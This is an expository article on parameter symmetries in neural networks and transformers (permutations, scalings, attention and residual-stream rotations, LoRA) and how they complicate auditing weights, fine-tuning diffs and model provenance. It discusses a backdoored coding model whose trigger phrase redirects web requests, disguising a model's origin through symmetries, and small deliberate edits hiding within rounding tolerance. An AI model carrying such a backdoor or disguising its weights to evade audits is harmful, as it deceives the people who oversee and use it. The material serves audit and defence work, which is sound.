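# Parameter symmetries and the auditing of neural network weights and fine-tuning diffs

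## Weight audits and networks that compute the same function

A parameter symmetry of a neural network is a rule for changing its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, without changing its output on any input. Most networks have many parameter symmetries, so two files of weights can differ in almost every number and still represent the same function. This complicates weight auditing, the practice of examining a model's weights to learn where the model came from or what someone trained into it. An auditor who compares two sets of weights has to separate differences in what the networks compute from differences in the order, scale and basis in which each file stores its weights.

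### Weights, hidden units and transformer blocks

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. In the simplest kind, each unit of a layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. An older one is tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Each has incoming weights, which determine its value, and outgoing weights, which multiply that value in the next layer. A layer's weights form a matrix with one row per unit, and the order of the rows is arbitrary.

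Most current language models are transformers, which stack such layers in repeated blocks. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. Each block has two main parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads carry information between positions. Each head uses a query matrix and a key matrix to compute how much one position should draw on another, a value matrix to pick out what to carry over, and an output matrix to add the result to the stream. The MLP then processes each position separately, using a wide layer of hidden units. Before each part, a normalization step scales the vector to a standard size and multiplies every coordinate by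 a learned gain. After the last block, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible next token. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) reports experiments on Gemma 3 270M, a small open model with 18 blocks, four attention heads per block, and a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens.

### What auditors ask of weights

Most organizations that build on language models take an existing base model and fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of examples. The diff is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's, computed tensor by tensor (a tensor is one stored array of numbers, usually a matrix). The usual measure of its size is the relative distance, which is the Frobenius norm of the diff (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by the Frobenius norm of the base weights. A full fine-tune can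 change every weight, while a LoRA adapter leaves a weight matrix frozen and adds the product BA of two thin matrices to it. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, if B has eight columns and A has eight rows, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

Auditors mostly want to know where such a model came from, whether it contains a hidden backdoor, and how much it changed and what it learned during fine-tuning.

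Checking where a model's weights came from matters because public records of their origin are poor. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and that over 60% of its models document no parentage. Uploaders can name a base model, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. In one resulting dispute, in July 2025, an anonymous group published a correlation of 0.927 between layer-by-layer statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated pairs score roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Alibaba's, the group's repository disappeared, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, define the question as whether two checkpoints (saved sets of weights) inherited weights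 from a common ancestor. A student model trained from fresh weights to imitate a teacher does not count as a descendant, however closely their outputs match, so similar behavior cannot settle the question.

A backdoor, also called a Trojan, is hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. Bulut's main example is a coding model that writes ordinary programs until the prompt contains a secret phrase, and then writes programs that send their web requests to a different host. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the auditor has a suspect checkpoint and a trusted reference model to compare it with, and has to find the phrase. Testing reveals the backdoor only if a test prompt contains the phrase, whereas the weights that produce the behavior are always in the file. This is a reason to examine the weights, but not evidence that doing so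 works better than running the model. Bulut's reviewer, a language model, caught more backdoors from a comparison of the two models' outputs, which took little compute, than from a summary of the diff.

The remaining question, about the extent and content of a fine-tune, arises even when nobody suspects an attack. A team that pays a supplier to adapt a model wants to compare what the update does with what the team requested. The size of the update is easy to compute. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight base models with their instruction-following versions and found average relative distances from 0.006 to 0.156. The update's content is harder to determine, but auditors can look beyond the weights. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) considers methods that compare weights alongside methods that compare activations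 (the values inside the model as it processes text) and output probabilities. Two models that compute the same function have the same output probabilities, but their weights and the activations of individual units can differ.

### A network with two hidden units

A network small enough to work out by hand already shows the difficulty. It has one input x, two relu hidden units without biases, and one output:

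f(x) = relu(2x) + 3 relu(−x)

The first unit has incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 1, and the second has incoming weight −1 and outgoing weight 3. For positive x, only the first unit has a nonzero output, so f(x) = 2x. For negative x, only the second does, so f(x) = −3x. For example, f(1) = 2 and f(−1) = 3. With the incoming weights listed first, the weight vector is (2, −1, 1, 3), and its length, or norm, is √15, about 3.87.

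Swapping the two units along with their outgoing weights changes the formula to 3 relu(−x) + relu(2x), which is the same sum in a different order. The weight vector becomes (−1, 2, 3, 1), which looks almost unrelated to the original by both distance and cosine. The distance between the two vectors is √26, about 5.10, which is more than the length of the original vector. Their cosine, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 2/15, or about 0.13.

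Now suppose we return to the original network, multiply the first unit's incoming weight by 10, and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The two changes cancel because relu(10z) = 10 relu(z). The vector is now (20, −1, 0.1, 3), about 18 from the original, and the network still computes f.

Finally, setting the first unit's outgoing weight to 0 gives the vector (2, −1, 0, 3), which is at distance 1 from the original and has a cosine of 0.97 with it. But the network now computes 3 relu(−x), which is 0 for every positive input.

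Raw distance ranks the three edits in reverse order. It can mislead an auditor because a large diff can leave the network's function unchanged, while a small diff can change it greatly.

Both errors occur in real models. Wang randomly reordered the 8,960 hidden units in one MLP of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The block's outputs changed by less than 0.00001 in absolute terms, which is rounding error, but the cosine between that MLP's weights and those of its instruction-tuned counterpart fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. Thakur and Khoury shuffled hidden units in public fine-tunes from four families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and weight cosine lost more than 93% of its signal in every case. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the units in place, as the cosine of about 1.000 before Wang's shuffle shows, so the errors are mainly a risk when someone deliberately disguises a model or when an audit compares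 separately trained models. Software can also disguise a model unintentionally. The tool that converts Llama-type models to GGUF, a popular format for distributing compressed models, permutes rows of the query and key matrices, and Bin Adil and Aamir had to undo this before they could match a converted model with its parent.

On the opposite error, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that zeroing a few individual weights seriously damages two OLMo models, of 1 and 7 billion parameters. But zeroing the largest-magnitude weights in Gemma-2-9B-it was harmless, so an auditor cannot find critical weights by magnitude alone.

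### Orbits, invariants and canonical forms

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the general definition. Let θ stand for all the weights, and let G be a group of transformations, meaning that any two combine into another in the group and each has an inverse. G is a parameter symmetry if f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every g in G, every θ and every input x. Each such g, like the swap above, is a function-preserving transformation. The symmetries a network has depend on its architecture. Units in a layer can be reordered if they all apply the same function. With ReLU, a unit's incoming weights can also be multiplied by a positive number if its outgoing weights are divided by the same number. Tanh doesn't allow this scaling, but because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the signs of all a unit's incoming and outgoing weights can be flipped together. Attention heads have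 other symmetries.

The orbit of a model is the set of all weight settings that function-preserving transformations can produce from it. Under reordering and positive scaling, the orbit of the two-unit network consists of every vector (2a, −b, 1/a, 3/b) with a and b positive, plus the same vectors with the two units swapped. These vectors form two separate, unbounded surfaces in four-dimensional space, so two equivalent networks can be arbitrarily far apart.

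An invariant is a quantity computed from the weights that is the same everywhere on an orbit. In the example, the products of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights add up to 2·1 + (−1)·3 = −1. This sum is an invariant because swapping the units only reorders it and scaling cancels inside each product. It also equals f(1) − f(−1), so two networks of this form with different sums must compute different functions. Networks with the same sum can still compute different functions. For example, relu(x) + 2 relu(−x) also gives −1 but differs from the original function.

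A canonical form picks one representative of each orbit, so that equivalent models become identical. One workable rule here is to rescale each unit so that its incoming weight is 1 or −1, then list the unit with the positive incoming weight first.

| Weights | Edit | Distance from original | Cosine | Sum of products | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 1, 3) | none | 0 | 1 | −1 | (1, −1, 2, 3) |
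| (−1, 2, 3, 1) | units swapped | 5.10 | 0.13 | −1 | (1, −1, 2, 3) |
| (20, −1, 0.1, 3) | first unit scaled by 10 | 18.02 | 0.64 | −1 | (1, −1, 2, 3) |
| (2, −1, 0, 3) | one outgoing weight set to 0 | 1 | 0.97 | −3 | (1, −1, 0, 3) |

The canonical form removes the first error completely, because the two harmless edits no longer appear as differences. It helps much less with the second, because putting weights in the same coordinates is not enough to show what a change does. In canonical form, the damaged network is at distance 2 from the original, about half the original's norm, but that distance doesn't reveal that the network has lost its output for all positive inputs.

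### How far a function determines its weights

A canonical form can catch every pair of equivalent networks only if there are no symmetries beyond the known ones. Zhao and colleagues credit the permutation symmetry to Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who described it in 1990. He also asked whether reordering and sign flips are the only symmetries of tanh networks, as Reed and Marks (1999) recount in *Neural Smithing*. Those two operations give a layer of H units 2^H · H! equivalent weight vectors, or 3.7 billion for ten units. (For the 8,960 units that Wang shuffled, the number of orderings has more than 31,000 digits.) Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, showed that a wedge or cone filling a tiny fraction of weight space contains a copy of every network, and that all the copies of a given optimum lie on one sphere. The swap in the example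 likewise kept the norm at 3.87, but relu scaling, which can change the norm, took it to about 20.

Héctor Sussmann answered Hecht-Nielsen's question in 1992 for tanh networks with one hidden layer. He showed that the function a network computes determines its weights, up to reordering units and flipping signs, provided that no unit can be removed without changing the output. In 1993 Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, extended the result to any number of layers, under conditions that almost all networks meet, such as having no zero weights and no two biases in a layer with the same absolute value. Their proof extends the output function to complex-valued inputs, where tanh has infinitely many poles (points where its value goes to infinity). How these poles cluster determines the number of layers and units, and their spacing determines the weights.

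Similar results for relu networks came later. Each relu unit puts a crease in the function where it switches between zero and positive output. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that the arrangement of these creases often suffices to recover the architecture, weights and biases, up to the symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, showed that whenever the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, there is a whole region of weight space in which the function determines the weights up to reordering and scaling. The set of functions such a network can compute therefore has as many degrees of freedom as the network has parameters, minus one for each hidden unit. The theorem does not cover the two-unit example, which has only one input, but the same formula holds there. Four weights minus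 two units leaves two degrees of freedom, which are the slopes on either side of zero. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) cites a similar result, with a negligible set of exceptions, for attention without positional encoding (the component that gives a transformer information about each token's position).

The damaged network is an exception that matters to an auditor. Its first unit has outgoing weight 0, so its incoming weight can be anything. The vectors (2, −1, 0, 3) and (−5, −1, 0, 3) compute the same function, yet no reordering or positive scaling turns one into the other, and the rule above gives them different canonical forms. For tanh networks, Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, repaired the canonical form by removing redundant units before fixing signs and sorting. Networks with redundant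 units are a vanishingly small share of all possible weight settings in that architecture, but trained weights are not a random sample, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that training may favor these networks for their simplicity. The problem is wider for relu networks, where Grillo and Montúfar also found whole regions of weight space in which no unit is removable but the weights can change continuously, beyond reordering and scaling, without changing the function. Two models with the same canonical form therefore compute the same function, but models with different canonical forms may do so too.

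## The function-preserving transformations of a transformer

Several parts of a transformer multiply a vector by one matrix and then by another, with nothing nonlinear in between. In these parts, anyone can change the first matrix and adjust the second to cancel the effect. A transformer therefore has many more parameter symmetries than the two-unit network, and most of them are continuous. In the formulas below, vectors are columns, x is the normalized input to a part of a block, and an arrow means "replace with". P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector, and D is a diagonal matrix, which multiplies each entry by its own factor.

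### Hidden units of the MLP

A standard MLP computes W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where the nonlinear function σ acts on each hidden unit separately. To reorder the units, make three replacements:

W₁ → PW₁, b₁ → Pb₁, W₂ → W₂Pᵀ

Since σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), Pᵀ restores the values to their original order. Every common type of MLP has this permutation symmetry. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) lists no other symmetry for a standard MLP with GELU, a smooth function similar to relu that GPT-2 uses.

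Relu also allows the positive scaling from the two-unit example, with one factor per unit:

W₁ → DW₁, b₁ → Db₁, W₂ → W₂D⁻¹

GELU does not allow this, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights changes the output. For example, GELU(2) is about 1.95, but twice GELU(1) is about 1.68. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) tabulates which pairs of transformer matrices can be scaled by inverse factors without changing the output, and excludes the GELU pair for this reason.

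Many recent language models, including the LLaMA family, use a gated MLP called SwiGLU:

W_down[Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)]

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and Swish is another smooth relative of relu. Each hidden unit now has a row in W_gate, a row in W_up and a column in W_down, and a reordering has to move all three. Scaling survives on one of the two paths:

W_up → DW_up, W_down → W_down D⁻¹, W_gate unchanged

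For a fixed gate value, a unit's output is proportional to its row of W_up, so the factors cancel. The gate's weights cannot be rescaled this way, because Swish, like GELU, does not commute with scaling. Kim uses one positive factor for a whole matrix, while *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) gives each hidden unit its own. Negative factors also work because the output is linear in W_up, whereas rescaling through a ReLU requires positive factors. The same argument applies whatever nonlinear function the gate uses, including GELU.

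Mixture-of-experts models have many MLPs in each block and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Kim notes that every expert has its own independent scalings, since the router doesn't use an expert's internal weights.

### Order and basis within attention

Let Q, K, V and O be the query, key, value and output matrices of one attention head, and d the head's width. For a position with vector x attending to a position with vector y, the head computes the score (Qx)ᵀ(Ky) = xᵀQᵀKy. Softmax converts the scores over all available positions into weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the vectors Vy with those weights and multiplies the result by O.

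The attention layer sums the outputs of its heads, so their order does not matter. Each head is a block of rows in the query, key and value matrices and a block of columns in the output matrix, and these blocks must move together when heads are reordered. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, found that a published graph encoding of attention treated some reorderings as harmless even though they mix coordinates of different heads and change the function. The encoding also left out valid reorderings of the value coordinates.

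Within a head, the scores depend on Q and K only through the product QᵀK. Any invertible d × d matrix S can therefore go between them:

Q → SQ, K → S⁻ᵀK

S⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of S. The new product is QᵀSᵀS⁻ᵀK, and the two inner factors cancel. The earlier scaling and reordering of coordinates are special cases, as are rotations. An invertible matrix has d² free entries, so this symmetry gives each head d² continuous degrees of freedom. Morrow (2026) shows in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* that any biases must change too, with b_Q → Sb_Q and b_K → S⁻ᵀb_K.

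Values and outputs have the same freedom, with a second invertible matrix T:

V → TV, O → OT⁻¹

Averaging over positions is linear, so T passes through the average and meets its inverse in O. A value bias becomes Tb_V.

Attention biases add further symmetries. In a model without rotary position embeddings, the key bias adds the same amount to all the scores of a given query. Adding a constant to every input doesn't change softmax's output, so the key bias can take any value without affecting the model's output. The value bias contributes the same vector, Ob_V, at every position because the attention weights add up to 1, and the layer's output bias can absorb this vector.

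Morrow also computes the share of an attention layer's parameter count that is redundant in this sense. If H heads divide the model's width equally, the share is 1/(2H), or 1/16 for eight heads. It falls as heads become narrower, because the number of free dimensions in each head grows with the square of its width.

### Rotary position embeddings

The count above assumes that queries and keys are multiplied directly, with no other operation between them. This is true of GPT-2, which adds position information to the token vectors before the first block, and of the original transformer, which uses fixed sine and cosine encodings. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* points out that the sine and cosine encodings only shift the input, so the group of symmetries stays the same.

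Most current open models instead use rotary position embeddings (RoPE). RoPE divides the d coordinates of each query and key into d/2 pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position t, it rotates the j-th plane by the angle tθ_j, where every plane has its own frequency θ_j. If R(t) stands for all these rotations together, the score between a query at position t and a key at position s is

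xᵀQᵀR(s − t)Ky

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives which transformations still preserve the attention scores. Suppose we multiply Q by S and K by a matrix S′. The scores stay the same for all weights and inputs only if SᵀR(τ)S′ = R(τ) for every offset τ. At offset 0 nothing rotates, so SᵀS′ must be the identity, which gives S′ = S⁻ᵀ as before. The other offsets then require S⁻ᵀR(τ) = R(τ)S⁻ᵀ, so S⁻ᵀ, and therefore S, must commute with every rotation the embedding applies.

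Few matrices S commute with the rotations at every offset. S cannot mix two planes, because they rotate at different speeds. Within a plane, S can only rotate and scale, so it acts as a 2 × 2 block with rows (a, −b) and (b, a), where a and b are not both 0. This is equivalent to treating the plane as the complex numbers and multiplying by a + bi. On the key side, the matching transformation rotates the plane by the same angle and scales it by the inverse factor.

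Suppose a head has width 2, and S doubles the first coordinate of queries and halves the first coordinate of keys. Without RoPE, S would leave every attention score unchanged, but with RoPE it can change them. For example, S turns the query (1, 0) into (2, 0) and leaves the key (0, 1) as it is. At offset 0, the score is 0 both before and after S is applied. At an offset where RoPE rotates the key by a quarter circle, to (−1, 0), S changes the score from −1 to −2.

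RoPE thus cuts the query-key freedom of a head from d² dimensions to d, as Wang and Wang (2026) note in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*. Each of the d/2 planes contributes two dimensions, an angle and a scale. The value-output matrix T keeps all d² dimensions, since RoPE doesn't rotate values. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* adds that if several planes share a frequency, S can mix them, so the group is larger. If a model rotates only some of its coordinates, S can still be any invertible matrix on the rest. Key biases are no longer redundant under RoPE, because the rotation makes their contribution depend on the offset.

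The restriction also explains why query and key rows are permuted in GGUF files. Under RoPE, a reordering that separates the two coordinates of a plane changes the function, unless the software running the model pairs coordinates differently. GGUF software uses a different pairing for Llama-type models, and the converter reorders the rows to match. Whether two files are equivalent can therefore depend on the code that runs them.

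### Shared keys and normalized queries

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, which saves memory when the model generates text. A shared key matrix can undergo only one change S⁻ᵀ, so all the query heads in its group must use the same S. Similarly, the shared value matrix can undergo only one change T, so every output block in the group must use T⁻¹. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* proves this for query-key rotations and Kim for scalings, and the same argument works for any allowed matrix. S and T can therefore be chosen once per group rather than once per head. Query heads can trade places within a group, and whole groups can trade places, but a query head cannot move to a different group.

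Some models also normalize each query and key to a standard length before comparing them. Kim observes that scaling one of the matrices, Q or K, then no longer has to be offset by scaling the other. Either can be multiplied by any positive number on its own without changing the model's output.

### Normalization gains and the residual stream

RMSNorm, the normalization in LLaMA and Qwen models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries before it applies the gains. The gains g and the next matrix W act one after the other, so scale can move between them with any nonzero factors:

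g → Dg, W → WD⁻¹

Every matrix that takes the normalized vector as input needs the compensating change. These are the query, key and value matrices of all heads for the norm before attention, and the gate and up matrices for the norm before a SwiGLU MLP. One choice of D sets every gain to 1 and moves the old gains into the next matrices, which is called folding. If all the gains in a published model equal exactly 1, somebody has probably folded them, but choosing other gains and compensating for them is just as easy.

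Folding opens up the largest single symmetry of the model. Let U be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, and rotate the whole residual stream by U:

- each token's embedding vector e → Ue
- each matrix W that adds its output to the stream → UW
- each matrix W that takes its input from the stream → WUᵀ

Any bias added to the stream also rotates. A vector's root mean square depends only on its length, so when all gains equal 1, rotating and then normalizing gives the same result as normalizing and then rotating. Each input matrix then undoes the rotation through Uᵀ. Every block must use the same U because all blocks share one stream. Theus and colleagues credit this observation to Ashkboos and colleagues, who used it to shrink models.

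GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the entries before scaling. Theus and colleagues show how to replace it with RMSNorm. Subtracting the average is the same as multiplying by the matrix I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where n is the width of the stream, I is the identity and 1 is a column of ones. The matrices that write to the stream can absorb this matrix, and those that read from the stream can absorb the gains, which leaves only the scaling for RMSNorm. The rewritten model computes the same function but needs different code, so the rewrite changes the architecture as well as the weights. If a model stores a single matrix for both the input embeddings and the final token scores, the file needs two matrices after folding, because only the output copy contains the last gains.

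Reordering the coordinates of the residual stream is a special case that needs no folding, as long as each gain moves with its coordinate. Kozyra and Bronstein wrote a compiler that derives such reorderings from a model's code. For GPT-2 Small, it finds 301 sets of coordinates that can be reordered independently of each other. One set is the residual stream, and each of the 12 blocks adds one for its MLP units and two for each of its 12 heads.

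Two smaller symmetries come from RMSNorm and softmax. RMSNorm discards the length of its input, so multiplying the embeddings and everything else that writes to the residual stream by the same positive number has no effect, apart from that of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. The softmax symmetry, which Zhao and colleagues point out, is that adding the same vector to every row of the final matrix changes every token's score by the same amount, so the model's probabilities stay the same.

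### LoRA adapters

For a LoRA adapter BA of rank r (the number of columns in B and of rows in A) and any invertible r × r matrix G,

(B, A) → (BG, G⁻¹A)

leaves the product the same, because GG⁻¹ is the identity. This is the two-layer linear network of Zhao and colleagues in another setting, and it holds for any base model. An adapter of rank 8 has 64 free dimensions for each matrix it modifies. Two adapter files can therefore disagree in every entry and make the same change to the model, and comparing B with B or A with A says little unless G is known. Comparing the products BA avoids the problem.

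An adapter also has to match the coordinates of its base model. If somebody replaces a query matrix Q with SQ, its adapter must change from BA to SBA, so B becomes SB. Attaching the old adapter to the new base gives SQ + BA, and the resulting model generally computes a different function from the original adapted model, even though the two bases compute the same function.

### Whether the list is complete for attention

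An auditor who removes all these symmetries would like to know that none are left. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove this for standard multi-head attention. For h heads, with query-key width d_k and value width d_v, the full group of symmetries is

((GL(d_k))^h × (GL(d_v))^h) ⋊ S_h

GL(d) is the group of invertible d × d matrices, and S_h is the group of reorderings of h heads. The ⋊ indicates that reordering the heads also reorders their matrices. The only freedom is in the choice of one matrix S and one matrix T per head and in the order of the heads. For rotary attention, the matrices that commute with the rotations replace GL(d_k). With standard frequencies, these matrices rotate and scale each plane separately.

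The theorem applies to generic weights, which must meet two conditions. The projection matrices must have full column rank, so that no coordinate of a head is redundant, and the heads' attention must satisfy a condition that Wang and Wang call head-wise controllability. The proof first characterizes the infinitesimal symmetries. It then shows that equivalent layers have the same attention weights up to the order of the heads, and that the query-key and value-output changes are independent of each other.

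*Functional Equivalence in Attention*, published in June 2026, derives the same groups in a different way, under more concrete conditions. All four matrices of every head must have rank d, and no two heads may have the same query-key product. With RoPE, each head has a family of query-key products, one for each offset. No two heads may have the same family, and no product may be zero. If two heads attended identically, only the sum of their value-output products would affect the output, so weights could shift between them. Almost all weight settings meet these conditions, but a model with a disabled or duplicated head does not.

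The proof starts from two layers that compute the same function and subtracts one from the other. This gives a single layer that has the heads of both and outputs zero on every input. Multiplying its output by the softmax denominators gives a sum of polynomials times exponentials. Heads with different attention patterns are linearly independent in such a sum, so they cannot cancel each other. Each head of the first layer must therefore match a head of the second that has the same attention pattern and the same value-output product. The rank condition then yields the matrices S and T that relate the two heads. Layers with different numbers of heads therefore cannot be equivalent under these conditions.

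The theorem also applies to grouped-query attention, because a grouped-query layer is a multi-head layer whose key and value matrices repeat across heads. If two heads share a key matrix of full rank before and after the change, they must have used the same S. *Power law graph attention* (2026) describes the algebra behind the rotary case as classical and notes that two earlier analyses had already linked the symmetries of rotary attention to the matrices that commute with its rotations.

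The two studies differ on whole models. Wang and Wang state that a model's symmetry group is the product of its layers' groups. That product cannot contain a rotation or reordering of the residual stream, which changes the embeddings and all layers at once. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* limits its theorem to one attention layer and reports no known complete characterization across the layers of a deep model. The second position fits the symmetries above better, so the list of symmetries has been shown to be complete for attention layers but not for entire transformers. Wang and Wang also tested GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Transformations from their group preserved the outputs to machine precision, and the others they tried caused large errors. These tests confirm that the listed transformations work, but the evidence that no others do comes from the proofs,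 because a finite number of tests cannot rule out every other transformation.

### Counting the freedom in a 7-billion-parameter model

LLaMA-2 7B has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, or 1,024 heads in total, each of width 128. Each head has 128² = 16,384 redundant dimensions in its value-output weights and, because the model uses RoPE, 128 in its query-key weights. Attention therefore has 1,024 × 16,512 = 16,908,288 redundant dimensions, or about 16.9 million. Without RoPE it would have about 33.6 million. The same formula reproduces Wang and Wang's figure of over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a 110-million-parameter transformer, if that model has 12 layers of 12 heads with width 64 and no RoPE.

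The other continuous symmetries add about 9 million. The residual stream of LLaMA-2 7B has 4,096 coordinates, and each MLP has 11,008 hidden units.

| Transformation | Free dimensions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix between value and output | 128² for each of 1,024 heads | 16,777,216 |
| Rotation and scaling of query-key planes | 128 for each of 1,024 heads | 131,072 |
| Scaling of up and down projections | 11,008 for each of 32 MLPs | 352,256 |
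| Rescaling of RMSNorm channels | 4,096 for each of 65 normalizations | 266,240 |
| Rotation of the residual stream | 4,096 × 4,095 / 2, once | 8,386,560 |

The sum is about 25.9 million, or 0.4% of the model's 6.7 billion parameters. Reorderings also preserve the function, but they are discrete and add no dimensions. With grouped-query attention and eight groups per layer, the first two rows would shrink to a quarter of their size, about 4.2 million together. These shares are small, but a single rotation of the residual stream changes nearly every matrix in the file.

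### Ordinary engineering that changes coordinates

People who prepare models for deployment routinely use these transformations, mostly for quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. A simple quantizer places evenly spaced levels between the largest positive and negative values in a group of numbers. A very large entry, called an outlier, spreads the levels apart and leaves few for the other entries.

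Range equalization reduces this problem by moving scale from places with large values to places with small ones. In *Gauge Quant*, Bento and Seabra (2026) describe SmoothQuant and AWQ as early methods that shift the difficulty of quantization between activations and weights. Both methods divide some channels by a factor and multiply the matching columns of the next matrix by the same factor. When the division is applied to the preceding normalization gains, this is exactly the RMSNorm rescaling above. For ReLU networks, Kim describes an older method, Equi-normalization, which rescales hidden units until the weights have the smallest possible norm.

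Rotation spreads an outlier over many coordinates. For example, a suitable rotation takes the vector (8, 0, 0, 0) to (4, 4, 4, 4). Its length is still 8, but its largest entry is halved, so the quantization levels can be twice as close together. QuaRot uses randomized rotations of this kind, and SpinQuant learns rotations that work well for a particular model. SliceGPT rotates the stream into a basis in which some coordinates matter little, then deletes those coordinates. The deletion does change the function.

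Bento and Seabra's own method, GaugeQuant, learns its rotations during a short period of further training. On LLaMA-2 7B with 4-bit weights, it reached a perplexity of 5.45 (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better), compared with 13.22 for a control that had the same training without the rotations. Perplexity was measured on only one passage of 2,048 tokens, and GaugeQuant did not improve this model's accuracy on reasoning tasks when both weights and activations were 4-bit. Still, the perplexity result shows that the choice of coordinates can strongly affect a quantized model, even though it does not change the original model's outputs.

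An auditor who finds a published model in unfamiliar coordinates should therefore consider ordinary explanations before suspecting concealment. The auditor may also need the software that came with the model. GaugeQuant can merge its value-output rotation into the stored matrices, but not its rotation of the MLP's hidden units. The gate acts on each unit separately, so a rotation that mixes units can't be merged into the earlier matrices. GaugeQuant therefore stores a rotated down projection and applies the matching rotation while the model runs. The standard code would omit that second rotation, so the same file would compute a different function.

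### Equivalent models can train differently

Two models on the same orbit give the same output for every input, but their outputs may differ after further training. Kim explains why for scaling. If we multiply one matrix of a pair by c and divide the other by c, the gradient of the first shrinks by a factor of c and the gradient of the second grows by the same factor. To keep the two models equivalent, an optimizer would have to take steps c times larger on the first matrix and c times smaller on the second. Standard optimizers don't do this. Adam, the most widely used family, largely cancels the scale of the gradients and takes steps of about the same size in both models.

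For example, a model with two weights, a and b, might output their product. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give 1. If a training step lowers both weights by 0.01, the first product becomes 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.980 and the second becomes 9.99 × 0.09 = 0.899.

Kim rescaled matrix pairs in a saved model with 123.8 million parameters and resumed training. The loss at the restart barely changed, but the final perplexity was 3.78 higher than in the run that resumed from the original. Rebalancing the paired matrices at intervals brought the final perplexity to within 0.02 of that run's. For an audit, this means that fine-tuning a disguised copy of a base model can produce a model that computes something different from what fine-tuning the base and then disguising the result would produce. Undoing the disguise recovers the common starting point but doesn't remove this difference.

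Optimizers can also use the symmetries without leaving the model in new coordinates. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) rotates each gradient, computes the training step in the rotated basis and rotates the step back. The paper relates the method to the rotational symmetries of the residual stream and of queries and keys.

### Rounding and exact equality

The formulas above are exact for real numbers, but computers round. How much the rounding matters depends on the transformation and the number format.

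Reordering is the mildest case because it keeps every stored number the same and changes only the order in which the computer adds terms. That is enough to change the last digits of a sum. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The tiny change in output after the MLP shuffle in Qwen2.5-1.5B has the same cause. Scaling by a power of two is equally mild because it changes only each number's exponent, unless the result is too large or too small for the format.

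Other scalings and general rotations produce numbers that the computer must round before storing. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for published weights, rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4%. For rotations, the errors are mostly small and partly average out. Bento and Seabra computed their rotations in 32-bit arithmetic. Before quantization, the rotated models matched the controls' perplexity to two decimals, at 9.56 for Qwen-2.5 0.5B and 4.08 for LLaMA-2 7B.

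An arbitrary invertible matrix S can cause more information to be lost to rounding. If S stretches one direction a million times more than another, the stretched direction dominates the entries of SQ, and rounding erases the other, which the inverse in K cannot recover. The risk grows with the ratio between the largest and smallest stretch, which is 1 for a rotation.

Rotating a model's weights before quantizing them to four bits gives a different function from quantizing them without rotating, which is why the rotation is done. Two quantized files made from one model in different coordinates are therefore only approximately equivalent, and in general no function-preserving transformation turns one exactly into the other.

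Auditors who test whether two models are equivalent therefore need a tolerance suited to the numerical format, because a check for identical numbers would reject nearly every legitimate conversion. But the tolerance can also let small deliberate edits through. Undoing a rotation returns the original weights plus rounding noise, and an edit no larger than that noise can't be distinguished from it by size alone.

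## Aligning two models and choosing a canonical form

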